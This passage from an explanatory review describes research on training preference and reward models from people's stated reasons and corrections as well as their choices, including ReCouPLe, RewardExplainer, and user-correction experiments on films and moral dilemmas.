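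The answers varied in quality. The researchers trained two versions of a program to predict each person's choices, one on ordinary choices only and the other with 20 of those replaced by the edited cases. On the same people's later choices, the first version was right 67.5% of the time and the second 63.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the edited cases helped more when people had made small changes, and large changes tended to make the predictions worse. A large change is safe but uninformative, because a planner who would switch to the cheap plan if it arrived two hours earlier might also switch if it arrived only ten minutes earlier.

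It is better to ask the expert for the smallest change that would reverse the choice, and then check the answer with a real choice. If a planner says that any plan more than two hours late is unacceptable, the experimenter can later show one that is three hours late and much cheaper. If the planner picks it, the two-hour limit was a justification or a rule with exceptions, and the model shouldn't treat it as fixed.

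## Training a preference model on reasons as well as choices

Suppose a robot arm has to learn to pick up a box large enough to store toys. A person compares pairs of recordings. In every pair, the arm picks up a large red box in one recording and a small blue box in the other, and the person always prefers the large box. A model that scores boxes by colour predicts every choice correctly, and so does one that scores them by size. Their predictions differ only when the large box is blue and the small one is red, and then the colour model makes the arm pick up the wrong box. The person's choices don't show whether colour or size matters, but the reason "because it is larger" does.

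*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) uses this example to introduce ReCouPLe, a method that fits a reward model to choices and reasons together. Colour is a spurious feature here because it correlates with the choice but didn't cause it.

### How ReCouPLe uses a reason

ReCouPLe turns recordings and sentences into vectors, which are lists of numbers, all of the same length. A language model called T5 converts the description of the task into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. A neural network, the encoder, converts each recording into a vector φ. Training changes the encoder and leaves T5 alone. A recording's utility is the dot product of its vector with the task's, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

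$$r = \phi \cdot \theta$$

The reason's vector also defines a direction. ReCouPLe splits each recording's vector into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

Taking the dot product of each part with θ gives two utilities, r∥ for what the reason covers and r⊥ for everything else. They add up to r.

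Suppose the vectors have only two entries. The first is 1 for a large box and 0 for a small one, and the second is 2 for a red box and 0 for a blue one. The task's vector is (1, 1), and the reason "because it is larger" has the vector (2, 0). For the large red box, φ is (1, 2) and ψ is (2, 0), so φ · ψ is 2. Dividing this by 4, the squared length of ψ, and multiplying by ψ gives (1, 0), the part of φ along the reason. The remainder, (0, 2), is at right angles to the reason.

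| Box picked up | φ | r∥ | r⊥ | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Small blue | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large blue | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Small red | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this model gives the large red box a 95% chance of being chosen over the small blue one, which fits the recorded choices well. But it gives the large blue box only a 27% chance of being chosen over the small red one.

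Training reduces a total penalty, or loss, with three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{reason}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{consistency}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{ratio}}$$

The reason loss trains the model to explain the person's choice by the reason alone. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to that choice when it uses only r∥. In the example, r∥ differs by 1 between the large red box and the small blue one, so the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31.

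The consistency loss discourages the model from explaining the choice by anything else. In the stricter variant, ReCouPLe-EC, it is the squared difference in r⊥ between the two recordings, which is 4 in the example. ReCouPLe-IC requires only that the chosen recording's lead in r∥ exceed its lead in r⊥. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{ineq}} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Delta r_{\parallel} - \Delta r_{\perp})}} + L_{\text{BT}}$$

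where Δ is the chosen recording's lead and the last term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the whole utility. With leads of 1 and 2, this comes to 1.31 + 0.05 = 1.36.

The ratio loss applies when r∥ makes up more than a set share of the utility. It keeps the encoder from discarding information missing from the reason, such as whether the arm finished the job.

Suppose training changes the vectors for the large red box and the small blue box to (3, 2) and (0, 2), respectively. The second entry is now the same for both boxes, so it might represent that the arm lifted something. The reason loss falls to 0.05 and the EC consistency loss to zero. If colour no longer affects the vectors, the large blue box has a 95% chance of being preferred to the small red one.

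### What connects "larger" to size

The example assumes that the first entry already represents size. The real encoder starts untrained, and with only a single task it could learn to represent colour along the reason's direction instead of size. If every large box in that task were red, the losses would be just as low.

In the experiments, a second task with the colours reversed prevents this. The larger cube was always red when the arm had to pick or pull it, and always blue when the arm had to place or push it. The same reason accompanied the choices in every task, so the same direction had to explain them all. A direction for size can do this, but a direction for colour can do it only if the encoder also learns to tell the tasks apart. In effect, repeating the reason informs the model that the choices in different tasks had the same cause.

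ReCouPLe is for options such as recordings, where nobody has listed the features. An experimenter whose options are tables of named features doesn't need it. In a table of transport plans, for example, the reason "because it was on time" already refers to a column, so the model can apply the reason directly to the weight on lateness.

### Swapped colours and new tasks

Hwang and colleagues trained their models in a simulator, then swapped the colours of the cubes and measured how often each model gave the higher score to the recording with the larger cube. One comparison model learned from the choices in each task separately, and another learned from the choices in all the tasks together. A third, called RFP, also required the chosen recording to score higher along the reason's direction, but didn't stop other features from explaining the choice. The table shows each model's accuracy averaged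 over the tasks. The models received either the cubes' sizes, colours and positions as numbers ("measurements") or pictures of the cubes ("images").

| Model | Measurements, 2 tasks | Measurements, 4 tasks | Images, 2 tasks | Images, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices, separate tasks | 69% | 81% | 39% | 32% |
| Choices, tasks together | 71% | 86% | 42% | 71% |
| RFP | 71% | 85% | 55% | 89% |
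| ReCouPLe-EC | 88% | 88% | 85% | 99% |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 72% | 82% | 68% | 99% |

The fairest comparison is with the model that learned from all the tasks together, because ReCouPLe did too. ReCouPLe-EC's advantage over that model was large with images. With measurements and four tasks, it was less than two points, probably because choices from tasks with opposite colours already indicated that size mattered. Nearly all the models scored well before the colours were swapped, so held-out accuracy on ordinary pairs would not have revealed the problem.

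Without the consistency loss, ReCouPLe's average with measurements and two tasks fell from 87% to 73%, close to the result from choices alone. So most of the benefit came from preventing features unrelated to the reason from explaining the choice. This helps when the reason is right but could do harm when it is wrong.

The less strict variant, ReCouPLe-IC, did better in a test with several reasons, where the spurious feature was background colour. After the colours were swapped, ReCouPLe-IC scored 79% and 90% on two pushing tasks, ReCouPLe-EC scored 71% and 76%, and the model trained on choices from both tasks scored 37% and 23%. Requiring everything outside the stated reason to be equal makes sense when one reason explains every choice, but less so when the recordings differ in several ways that matter.

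Hwang and colleagues also tested whether what a model learns from reasons carries over to a new task. They trained models on pushing a puck, pushing it around a wall, and lifting it over a wall, with 2,000 pairs for each task, then tested the models on lifting the puck with no wall in the way. ReCouPLe-EC predicted 66% of the choices, ReCouPLe-IC 63%, and the model trained on choices alone 55%. This is modest evidence, because with only 100 test pairs each figure is uncertain by about nine points either way. ReCouPLe-EC also did slightly worse than the choices-only model on one of the training tasks, pushing the puck around a wall (84% against 89%).

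### Nobody wrote those reasons

No person gave any of the reasons in these experiments or made any of the choices. In the cube tests, a program always chose the larger cube and attached the same reason, that the cube was larger. In the tests with varied reasons, the program calculated how much each component of the true reward favoured the chosen recording, then drew a reason at random:

$$P(\text{reason } j) = \frac{e^{\Delta_j}}{\sum_k e^{\Delta_k}}$$

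Here Δ is the advantage that a component gave the chosen recording. In the earlier cargo example, the punctual plan's advantages are 2 for lateness and −1 for flying hours, so a simulated planner who chose it would cite punctuality 95% of the time and flying hours 5% of the time. Hwang and colleagues intended the random draw to imitate a person who usually names the main factor and occasionally a lesser one.

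These reasons were mostly accurate because the program had access to what had determined the choice. The choice blindness experiments suggest that real people often don't know what determined their choices. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons may be unreliable or expensive in practice.

The artificial reasons also make it hard to say how many reasons an expert would need to give. In two tasks, using measurements, Hwang and colleagues kept the reasons for only some of the pairs and tested ReCouPLe-EC with swapped colours.

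| Pairs with a reason | Picking | Placing |
|---|---|---|
| None (choices, tasks together) | 60% | 82% |
| 25% | 78% | 94% |
| 50% | 77% | 95% |
| 100% | 82% | 94% |

A quarter of the reasons gave most of the benefit, but they were all the same sentence, so an experimenter who had heard it once could have copied it to the other pairs. An expert who chooses one plan for its punctuality and the next for its rest stops would probably have to explain many more choices.

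The wording mattered less. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the sentence with 16 paraphrases for each task, including "smaller cube is not picked", ReCouPLe-EC's accuracy rose slightly, to 87% for picking and 97% for placing.

### Comparing options feature by feature

An earlier method asks people about named features instead of free-form reasons. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, had people choose between two mushrooms, then say which one's colour they preferred, which one's size, and so on. They assumed that a mushroom's utility is a sum of separate contributions from its features. The Bradley–Terry formula can then predict the answer about each feature as well as the overall choice, and training minimises a weighted combination of the two losses:

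$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{options}} + \beta\,L_{\text{features}}$$

Asking a planner which of two plans is better on a single attribute is useful when it's unclear which direction the planner prefers. One question about crew type would have shown LEAP's designers whether their planner preferred a basic or an augmented crew. Asking about lateness would be pointless, because everyone prefers less of it. None of these answers shows how many extra flying hours the planner would accept to save an hour's delay, so designers still have to learn that from the planner's overall choices.

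Peng and colleagues also asked people which features had mattered and treated the ones they didn't mention as irrelevant. They created new training pairs by swapping the values of the unmentioned features between the two options and keeping the same winner. If two plans differ on four features and the planner mentions only lateness, there are seven ways to swap one or more of the other three, so one choice yields eight training pairs, including the original.

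Suppose a planner picks a plan that is an hour earlier and uses six fewer flying hours, "because it was on time". Swapping the flying hours creates a pair in which the earlier plan uses six more, but the method still labels that plan the winner. With the invented weights used earlier, the earlier plan gains 2 for punctuality but loses 3 for flying time, so the planner would choose it only 27% of the time. The stated reason was true but incomplete, and the method turned it into a false training example. An experimenter can reduce this risk by asking planners which features made no difference, instead of assuming that the features they didn't mention made none.

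In tests with mushrooms and flight bookings, Peng and colleagues learned accurate preferences from fewer comparisons when they combined feature questions with swaps than when they used only one source of information. They report that the extra questions didn't significantly increase people's effort. A transport plan takes longer to assess than a mushroom, so planners' extra effort would need to be measured separately. RFP, the comparison model in the ReCouPLe experiments, is a version of this method for options without named features.

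### Asking a language model for the reason

Language models can write reasons for thousands of existing choices at little cost. *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used such reasons with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a copy of the model from before training.

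They started from a rule of probability:

$$P(\text{choice and reason}) = P(\text{choice}) \times P(\text{reason} \mid \text{choice})$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the model can learn from the choice and the reason with

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma \log P(\text{reason} \mid \text{question, answers, choice})$$

where γ controls how much the reason counts. During training, the model therefore learns to write the explanation for a choice as well as to favour the chosen answer.

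Just and colleagues report that training on reasons as well as choices matched the performance of ordinary DPO with as little as a third of the data. With equal data, it improved the win rate against the starting model by 8 to 9%. The trained models were also less prone to excessive length and false claims. Even reasons written by language models with eight billion parameters or fewer were useful.

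According to their mathematical analysis, a reason is most informative when it predicts the choice well and a prediction from the answers alone would tend to be biased. For example, a model might have learned that people prefer longer answers. If someone chooses a shorter answer and gives its conciseness as the reason, that reason corrects the bias more directly than the choice alone.

A machine that sees only the options and the choice has no other information about the person who chose, so the reason it gives can only add knowledge of why people usually prefer such options. It resembles the outsiders in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, who guessed what would affect a judgement without having made it. The guess may be right for a typical choice, and a model with little data will benefit from it. But if a planner rejected a plan because crews have had trouble at one of its airfields, a machine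 without that information will probably cite lateness or flying hours instead.

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) used GPT-4o to guess users' reasons for 18,319 choices between answers. The researchers told GPT-4o which answer the user had picked, and found that this worked better than asking which answer it would choose itself. The guesses yielded a list of 4,469 distinct preferences. The list may describe plausible preferences well, but the users never said whether they held them.

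### Keeping the reasons that predict the choice

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, added a check on machine-written reasons. For each of about 80,000 human choices between two images, they gave a large "teacher" model the images and the choice, and had it write an explanation that scored each image on qualities such as faithfulness to the request. They then gave the teacher the images and its explanation, but not the choice, and asked which image people had preferred. They kept the explanation only if the teacher answered correctly, which happened about 72% of the time. Finally, they trained a smaller "student" model to write an explanation and predict the choice from the images alone.

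On five tests, the student agreed with human choices 64 to 80% of the time. It slightly outperformed its teacher, which scored 64 to 76%. A student of the same size that simply copied the teacher's judgements scored 57 to 66%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the student's advantage to their way of producing reasons. However, the teacher made the copied judgements without access to the human choices, so the advantage could also come from the choices themselves. Training the same student on the same 80,000 choices without explanations would be a better test of the reasons.

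The filter removes explanations that don't fit the choice, but it can keep false ones, so the 72% figure doesn't show how many explanations were true. An explanation that named a winner on each quality could reveal the choice even if its details were wrong. The teacher could also see the images during the check and would often have picked the right one without the explanation.

### Editing an option to test a reason

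*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harder it is to identify the cause of a choice than to predict the choice. It uses a program of the same name to explain the scores of existing reward models. For each pair of answers, the program proposes features that may raise the reward model's score, such as precise statements of uncertainty.

The researchers tested each proposal with two edits. A language model added or strengthened the feature in the lower-scoring answer, then removed or weakened it in the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the proposal was right, the first edit should raise the score and the second should lower it. The researchers then trained RewardExplainer to prefer proposals that had passed both tests over those that hadn't. The table gives results for one reward model and one version of RewardExplainer.

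| Source of the explanation | Predicted which answer scored higher | Passed both edits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of features | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 36% |
| RewardExplainer, before learning from edits | 74% | 32% |
| RewardExplainer, after learning from edits | 92% | 48% |

Even the best explanations, which predicted the higher-scoring answer 92% of the time, passed both edit tests less than half the time. Wang and colleagues' filter checks only the prediction, which is the easier test. The editing itself may have caused some of the failures, since rewriting a sentence to remove one feature can change others. Some explanations may also have passed by luck, because the score only had to move in the right direction.

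The edits also exposed superficial preferences. One reward model appeared to favour padding, polished wording and firm language. "You should expect around 70% accuracy" is firmer than "You can expect around 70% accuracy", but contains no more information.

He and colleagues used these findings to retrain the reward models. They added one of the superficial features to an answer that people had rejected, checked that the preferred answer was still better, and trained the model to keep choosing it. For the model in the table, accuracy on a test of resistance to such features rose from 70.2% to 77.8%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8%, so more than half of the gain may have come from extra training alone. A second reward model improved by a similar amount, and a third by only one point.

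The same edits could test a model trained on an expert's reasons. If a planner says that punctuality decided a choice, the experimenter can edit the chosen plan to make it less punctual and see whether the model's score for it falls. The model can score thousands of edited plans, far more than a planner could judge without tiring. A lower score shows only that the model's scoring matches the stated reason, and the planner may still be wrong about what decided the choice.

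### When the reason is wrong

A preference model can treat an unreliable reason as evidence of what decided the choice. Suppose a planner picks a plan that is earlier and cheaper than the alternative, and the two features are equally likely to have decided the choice. If the planner names the true cause 90% of the time, the reason provides 0.53 bits of information, as much as the choice between the cheap and punctual plans in the earlier example. At 70% accuracy, it provides only 0.12 bits.

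Several reasons of the weaker kind can still be convincing together. If a planner gives lateness as the reason five times in a row, and the errors in those reasons are independent, the chance that lateness is the true cause rises from 50% to almost 99%. But the errors may not be independent, because a planner who always writes "on time" to please a superior will write it whatever the true cause was.

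A false reason does more damage in some methods than in others. Suppose rest quality decided a choice, but the planner wrote "because it was on time". ReCouPLe-EC would penalise the model for using rest quality to explain the choice, which would suppress the true cause. ReCouPLe-IC would leave rest quality some influence. Swapping the unmentioned features would create false training pairs. The DPO method leaves the term for the choice unchanged, but the same network must also learn to produce the false explanation.

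The experimenter can choose how much weight to give the reasons by comparing models with different settings, such as several values of γ. This comparison works best on held-out choices where features that usually occur together do not. If every punctual plan in the test is also cheap, a model that has learned the wrong reason will still do well.

### Reasons people wrote themselves

Some recent datasets include people's own reasons. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people compared each pair of AI answers, on subjects including science and programming, and each explained their choice in one or two sentences. The researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most closely with each other. This removes careless mistakes, but also some of the disagreement that reasons could help explain.

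*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used people's written criticisms to train reward models that explain their choices. A model earned more reward when its explanation resembled the human criticism. Most recorded choices have no human criticism, so a second model learned to estimate this part of the reward for them.

In *EnGRICH* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues explain why rewarding correct choices alone isn't enough. A model choosing between two answers is right half the time by luck, and training then rewards whatever bad explanation came with the lucky choice. They had human explanations for 12,000 of their 60,000 pairs, all from the HelpSteer3 collection. A language model turned each explanation into a list of key points, and another model learned to produce such lists for the remaining pairs. A checker then compared the reward model's explanation with the list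 and gave it a score:

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

Here *m* is the number of points the explanation got right, *u* the number it left out and *e* the number it got wrong. An explanation with three points right, one missing and one wrong scores 0.67. If the wrong point had been missing instead, the explanation would have scored 0.75, so an error lowers the score more than an omission does.

The reward was 0 for a wrong choice and 1 plus a bonus proportional to *q* for a correct one, so a good explanation couldn't make up for a wrong choice. When every attempt at a pair failed, the model could try again with the list of key points and a note of what it had missed, but it wasn't told the right answer.

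Li and colleagues report that their method did better than training on choices alone in all seven tests, with both starting language models. This is encouraging evidence that explanations for a fifth of the pairs can help with the rest. But none of their six comparison methods replaced the human explanations with machine-written ones, so we can't tell from the results whether it mattered that people wrote them. The benefit may also come partly from the checker and the second attempts.

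### Evidence from experts

There is little evidence that experts' own reasons improve a preference model. None of these studies collected experts' reasons for their pairwise choices and then tested whether those reasons helped predict the same experts' later choices.

A trial with ten public-safety experts is closer to this section's topic in its subject than in its design. In *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments*, Ray, Pandey and Ahmed (2026) asked the experts, who had a median of 13.5 years' experience, to direct a drone searching for a missing backpacker in the Colorado mountains. The experts marked places to visit or avoid, gave directions such as "Go west of the field", and named landscape features as priorities. A program called RINAO estimated from this how much each feature mattered to them.

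RINAO treats a stated priority as a starting estimate. A map feature, such as trails or tree cover, normally begins with an expected weight of 0 and high uncertainty. If the expert makes it a priority, it begins with an expected weight of 6 and less uncertainty. The places the expert marks can then move the weight up or down. This is a cautious way to use what experts say, because other evidence can outweigh it.

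Ray and colleagues compared RINAO with a program that learned from routes the experts had drawn. When the experts later chose between pairs of routes, RINAO correctly predicted 57% of their choices and the other program 49%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experts also listed and ranked the features that mattered to them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with these rankings, RINAO's estimates scored 0.18 and the other program's 0.17. The scores were low partly because several experts listed peaks and ridges, which weren't among the map features available to either program.

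The experts stated general priorities before choosing, rather than reasons for particular choices. The two programs also differed in several ways, and there was no version of RINAO without the priorities, so the trial can't show how much the priorities contributed. The storm-avoidance experiment described earlier included such a comparison and found no overall improvement, but its participants weren't experts.

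To test directly whether experts' reasons improve a preference model, researchers could have experts choose between two options at a time and explain each choice. They could then train one model on the choices alone, a second on the choices and the experts' reasons, and a third on the choices and machine-written reasons. If the machine-written reasons helped just as much, there would be little point in asking the experts for theirs. A fourth model could use the experts' reasons shuffled among the pairs, to check that any improvement depended on matching each reason to its choice. All four models should be tested on new choices by the same experts, including some where features that usually occur together appear separately.

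The test should also account for the time experts spend giving reasons. If an expert needs a minute to choose and 30 seconds to explain, they can make 40 choices with reasons in an hour, or 60 without. The reasons are worth collecting only if the 40 explained choices produce a better model than the 60 unexplained ones.

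## Letting the person correct what the model inferred

Writing a reason takes an expert's time, and somebody then has to translate it into the model's features. Both steps take less work if the model suggests a reason for the expert to check. When the planner picks the punctual plan, the screen shows "You put on-time delivery ahead of flying hours", and the planner confirms, changes or removes the statement. LEAP's experts did something similar when they edited the thresholds in a finished trade-off tree.

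The planner only has to recognise a good description of the preference rather than write one, but can correct only the statements on the screen. If an airfield's bad record decided the choice and no feature covers it, the planner can reject every statement and the model still won't learn why. A reason in free text could have mentioned the airfield. People may also accept whatever the model proposes. A planner who would have written "better rest stops" may agree with a plausible statement about punctuality.

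### Asking why until the model agrees

In 2012, Visser and colleagues proposed a program that asks for an explanation whenever a choice contradicts its model, then asks follow-up questions to find the error. Suppose the model ranks flying hours first and lateness second, but the planner picks the punctual plan "because it was on time". According to the model, flying hours should have decided the choice, so the program asks about them, because the choice alone doesn't show how to correct the model. The program swaps the two if the planner replies that lateness matters more, and deletes flying hours from the model if the planner replies that they don't matter at all.

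The program keeps asking until its model both picks the punctual plan and gives lateness as the reason. Visser and colleagues hadn't built the program or tried it on users, and they left open how to stop a new correction from undoing earlier ones. A single explanation is also enough to change the model, so a planner who writes "on time" out of habit would reorder its features.

### Ten dimensions with names

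*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) treats corrections more cautiously, as evidence to combine with the choices. Like ReCouPLe, its method is for options whose features nobody has listed, such as films and moral dilemmas. An encoder turns the text describing each option into a list of 4,096 numbers. Twenty choices are too few to determine a weight for each number, so the method first reduces the list to ten dimensions that people can understand.

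A language model receives 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different, and writes five reasons why somebody might choose each option, for a total of 1,000 reasons. Each reason must describe a general taste, such as a liking for historical detail, and not comment on one film.

The language model then merges reasons that mean the same thing and condenses them into dimensions, each with a name and a description of its low and high ends. The film dimensions include emotional depth, action intensity and humour intensity. The dilemma dimensions include privacy, moral integrity and financial prudence. The researchers kept the ten dimensions on which the options varied most.

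Next, the language model compares options on one dimension at a time, for example judging which of two films has more action. It judges each pair in both orders, and the researchers discard judgements that change with the order. A Bradley–Terry model turns the rest into an action score for every film.

Finally, a regression ties the dimension to a direction in the encoder's numbers. The direction is itself a list of 4,096 numbers, *v*, and its dot product with a film's numbers approximates the film's action score. If δ is the difference between two films' lists, then

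$$u_k = v_k \cdot \delta$$

is the difference between the films on dimension *k*. Ten of these differences replace the original 4,096, and the model needs only ten weights, written θ, to describe a person's preferences.

### From a choice to a statement, and back

After each choice, the screen shows statements about the person's preferences on the three dimensions where the two options differ most, relative to each dimension's usual range. For films, each statement uses one of five levels of preference, from "prefer to skip" to "love". If the chosen film has far more action than the rejected one, the statement is that the person loves action intensity.

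That statement is based on one pair of films and ignores the person's earlier choices. It describes how the chosen film differed from the other and presents that difference as a possible preference. Someone who chose the film for its cast and put up with the action would see the same statement.

In one version, people can confirm a statement or remove it. In the other, they can choose a different level. Removing a statement counts as zero, so only the second version lets people report the opposite preference.

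The program averages the answers for each dimension. Suppose, with invented values, that the five levels count as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. A person who confirms "love" for action twice, removes it once and confirms "aren't into" once gets an average of 0.75. The program rescales the ten averages so that, taken together, they are as large as the weights fitted to the choices alone. The result, θ̄, acts as a prior, an estimate that the choices can then revise. The final weights are those that minimise

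$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \sigma\big((2y_t-1)\,u_t\cdot\theta\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta-\bar\theta\|^2$$

The first term is the standard Bradley–Terry loss over the *T* choices. The logistic function σ turns a utility difference into a probability, and *y* is 1 if the person chose the first option and 0 if they chose the second, so 2*y* − 1 gives the difference the right sign. The second term is the usual penalty on large weights. The third penalises weights that depart from the person's corrections. A larger μ gives the corrections more influence, and they have none when μ is zero.

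The third term can help when the choices fit many pairs of weights equally well. In the earlier example, where one plan was always an hour earlier and two flying hours shorter, the penalty on large weights gave weights of 0.4 for lateness and 0.8 for flying hours. If the planner confirms the statement about lateness and removes the one about flying hours, and μ is small but much larger than λ, the weights become about 1.12 and 0.44. The predicted chance of picking a plan that is an hour earlier but two flying hours longer then rises from 23% to 56%. A planner who cared only about lateness would pick that plan 88% of the time, so the correction moves the prediction about halfway to that figure.

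If the planner confirms both statements without reading them, and the statements' values are proportional to the differences between the plans, the weights stay at 0.4 and 0.8. The statements only repeat how the chosen plan differed from the rejected one, which the choices had already shown, so careless agreement counts the same evidence twice.

### Two experiments with 20 choices each

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and analysis plans published beforehand. They recruited paid participants online. In one experiment, 450 people considered moral dilemmas and chose the more ethical or understandable of two actions. In the other, 449 people chose the film they would rather watch at that moment. Each person made 20 choices. In each experiment, about a third of participants only chose, a third also confirmed or removed statements, and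 a third also adjusted levels.

The researchers measured held-out accuracy by leaving out each choice in turn, fitting the model to the other 19 and checking whether it predicted the missing one. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Comparison | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions, against ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Confirming or removing, against named dimensions alone | +4.5 | −0.7 |
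| Choosing a level, against named dimensions alone | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Ten random directions are a weak baseline because on average they would capture about 0.2% of the variation among the options, while the named dimensions captured about 15%. The ten unnamed directions along which the options vary most are a stronger baseline. The named dimensions predicted choices better than these on dilemmas and about as well on films. Naming the dimensions therefore did not reduce accuracy, and without names people would have had nothing to correct.

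A gain of 4.5 points is about one more correct prediction in every 22 choices. The gap between 4.5 and 2.3 on dilemmas could be due to chance, as could the small loss on films. Confirming and removing may have failed on films because people couldn't use them to report a dislike, although the same restriction applied to dilemmas, where the confirm-and-remove version did at least as well as the other.

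The gains also depended on how much weight the corrections received. The figures above use settings tuned on other participants. With the settings used during the experiments, the gains were 1.8 and 1.1 points on dilemmas and 0.1 and 0.5 on films, and only the 1.8-point gain was clearly more than chance. Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend a pilot with about 50 people to tune the settings for a new subject, which is difficult when there are only a dozen experts.

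It is also uncertain how much of the gain came from people's corrections. The comparison model had no prior, and pulling the weights towards an average of the observed differences might help even if everyone had accepted every statement. Refitting the model as though they had would show how much the corrections added. Wojtowicz and colleagues also don't say whether they left out the answers about a choice's statements when they left out that choice. Those answers partly reveal the choice, because the proposed level depends on which option the person picked. If the answers stayed in, the reported gains are too high. The published code and data should make both points easy to check.

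With few choices, the model with corrections did much better than the one without, but the gap closed as choices accumulated. This is encouraging for work with experts, although the experiments compared the models at equal numbers of choices rather than equal amounts of the person's time.

### Preferred, but no more accurate

After the 20 choices, participants who had made corrections saw two profiles of their preferences, one fitted with the corrections and one without, and said which was more accurate. They also rated one prediction from each model about a pair of options, where possible a pair on which the models disagreed. In this table, positive ratings favour the model with corrections, and the accuracy gains are for the settings that produced the profiles.

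| Group | Gain in accuracy (points) | Preference for its profile | Advantage in prediction rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, confirm or remove | 1.8 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Dilemmas, choose a level | 1.1 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Films, confirm or remove | 0.1 | 1.07 | 0.70 |
| Films, choose a level | 0.5 | 1.37 | 0.52 |

All four groups preferred the corrected profile and its predictions by more than chance would explain. Yet the film groups, whose accuracy barely changed, liked their corrected profiles about twice as much as the dilemma groups did. Tuning the settings did not improve accuracy for the film group that confirmed or removed statements.

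People may have recognised their own answers in the profile. Somebody who has just confirmed several times that they love suspense will probably agree with a profile that puts suspense near the top. The profile could also be right about their general tastes, while their 20 choices of what to watch that day depended on mood or a favourite actor. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

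The ratings of predictions may also be unreliable, because participants saw the predicted choice highlighted before they judged it, and a plausible prediction could have persuaded them. It would be better to have them choose first and then compare their choice with the prediction.

The ratings did partly track accuracy. Participants who only made choices had no corrections to recognise, yet they rated the predictions from named dimensions, which really were more accurate, well above those from random directions. So people can notice a large improvement, but they may also report one that didn't happen.

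Giving feedback can also lower people's opinion of a system. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) describes an experiment in which giving feedback to a simulated program for detecting objects in images made people trust it less and think it less accurate. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, report that the effect depends on how subjective the task is. Perhaps feedback lowers trust in a detector by drawing attention to its mistakes, whereas correcting a profile makes it feel like one's own.

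An organisation that judged the film system by satisfaction would have concluded that confirming and removing statements made it better at predicting choices. Satisfaction is a reasonable measure of whether people accept the model's description of them, but testing whether the model predicts their choices requires choices they made without seeing its statements or predictions.

### How readily people agree

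In the version with levels, the screen pre-selected a level and people could change it. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't report how often people did, but a study of a similar setup gives reason to worry.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 online workers label excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York, and about community problems in Boston. Five people labelled each excerpt. For the New York excerpts, a majority of workers applied 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested when they saw no suggestions, and 81 to 87% when they saw them, depending on the display. With the suggested labels already highlighted, all five workers agreed on 38% of them, up from 8% without suggestions.

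Some of this agreement may be reasonable, since a suggestion can remind people of a label they had overlooked. But the agreement changed the findings. The label for people who based their vaccine decisions on data was given to four excerpts without suggestions and to 19 with them. The workers also felt more confident with suggestions but were no faster.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' labels to grade GPT-4. Its average score was 0.47 against labels from people who hadn't seen its suggestions, and 0.79 against labels from people who had. Grading a preference model by how many of its statements people confirmed would inflate its score in the same way.

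These workers weren't experts, and a planner with firm views might disagree more readily. An experimenter can test this by occasionally showing a statement that contradicts the choice, such as "You don't mind late deliveries" after the planner has accepted two extra flying hours to deliver on time. If planners confirm those statements too, their other confirmations mean little. The experimenter should leave the answers to these false statements out when fitting the model.

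### Stating the doubt before the choice

A model can also show people what it is uncertain about before they choose. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a program name the feature it was uncertain about and prompt people to concentrate on it while choosing between two movements of a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The program's starting prior had low uncertainty about features it had already learned well and high uncertainty about the named one, so it picked pairs that differed on that feature.

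Twelve people tried the program with and without each of these changes, making ten choices for each of two tasks. Both changes significantly improved what the program learned, and they worked best together. Naming the feature also made the choices easier and reduced the reported workload, but participants' rankings showed no significant preference for the versions that named it. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature, and another liked balancing the features personally. A study of 12 people could easily have missed a real preference. Still, it is a useful counterpart to the film result, because learning improved here without a clear gain in popularity.

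The participants were also applying a goal the researchers had given them, such as keeping the cup away from a laptop. The program always had information identifying the feature in doubt. In simulations where it had to work this out, naming the feature helped at first but could hurt later. If people consider only the distance to the laptop, their answers don't show how much that distance matters compared with keeping the cup upright.

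### Dimensions from a language model

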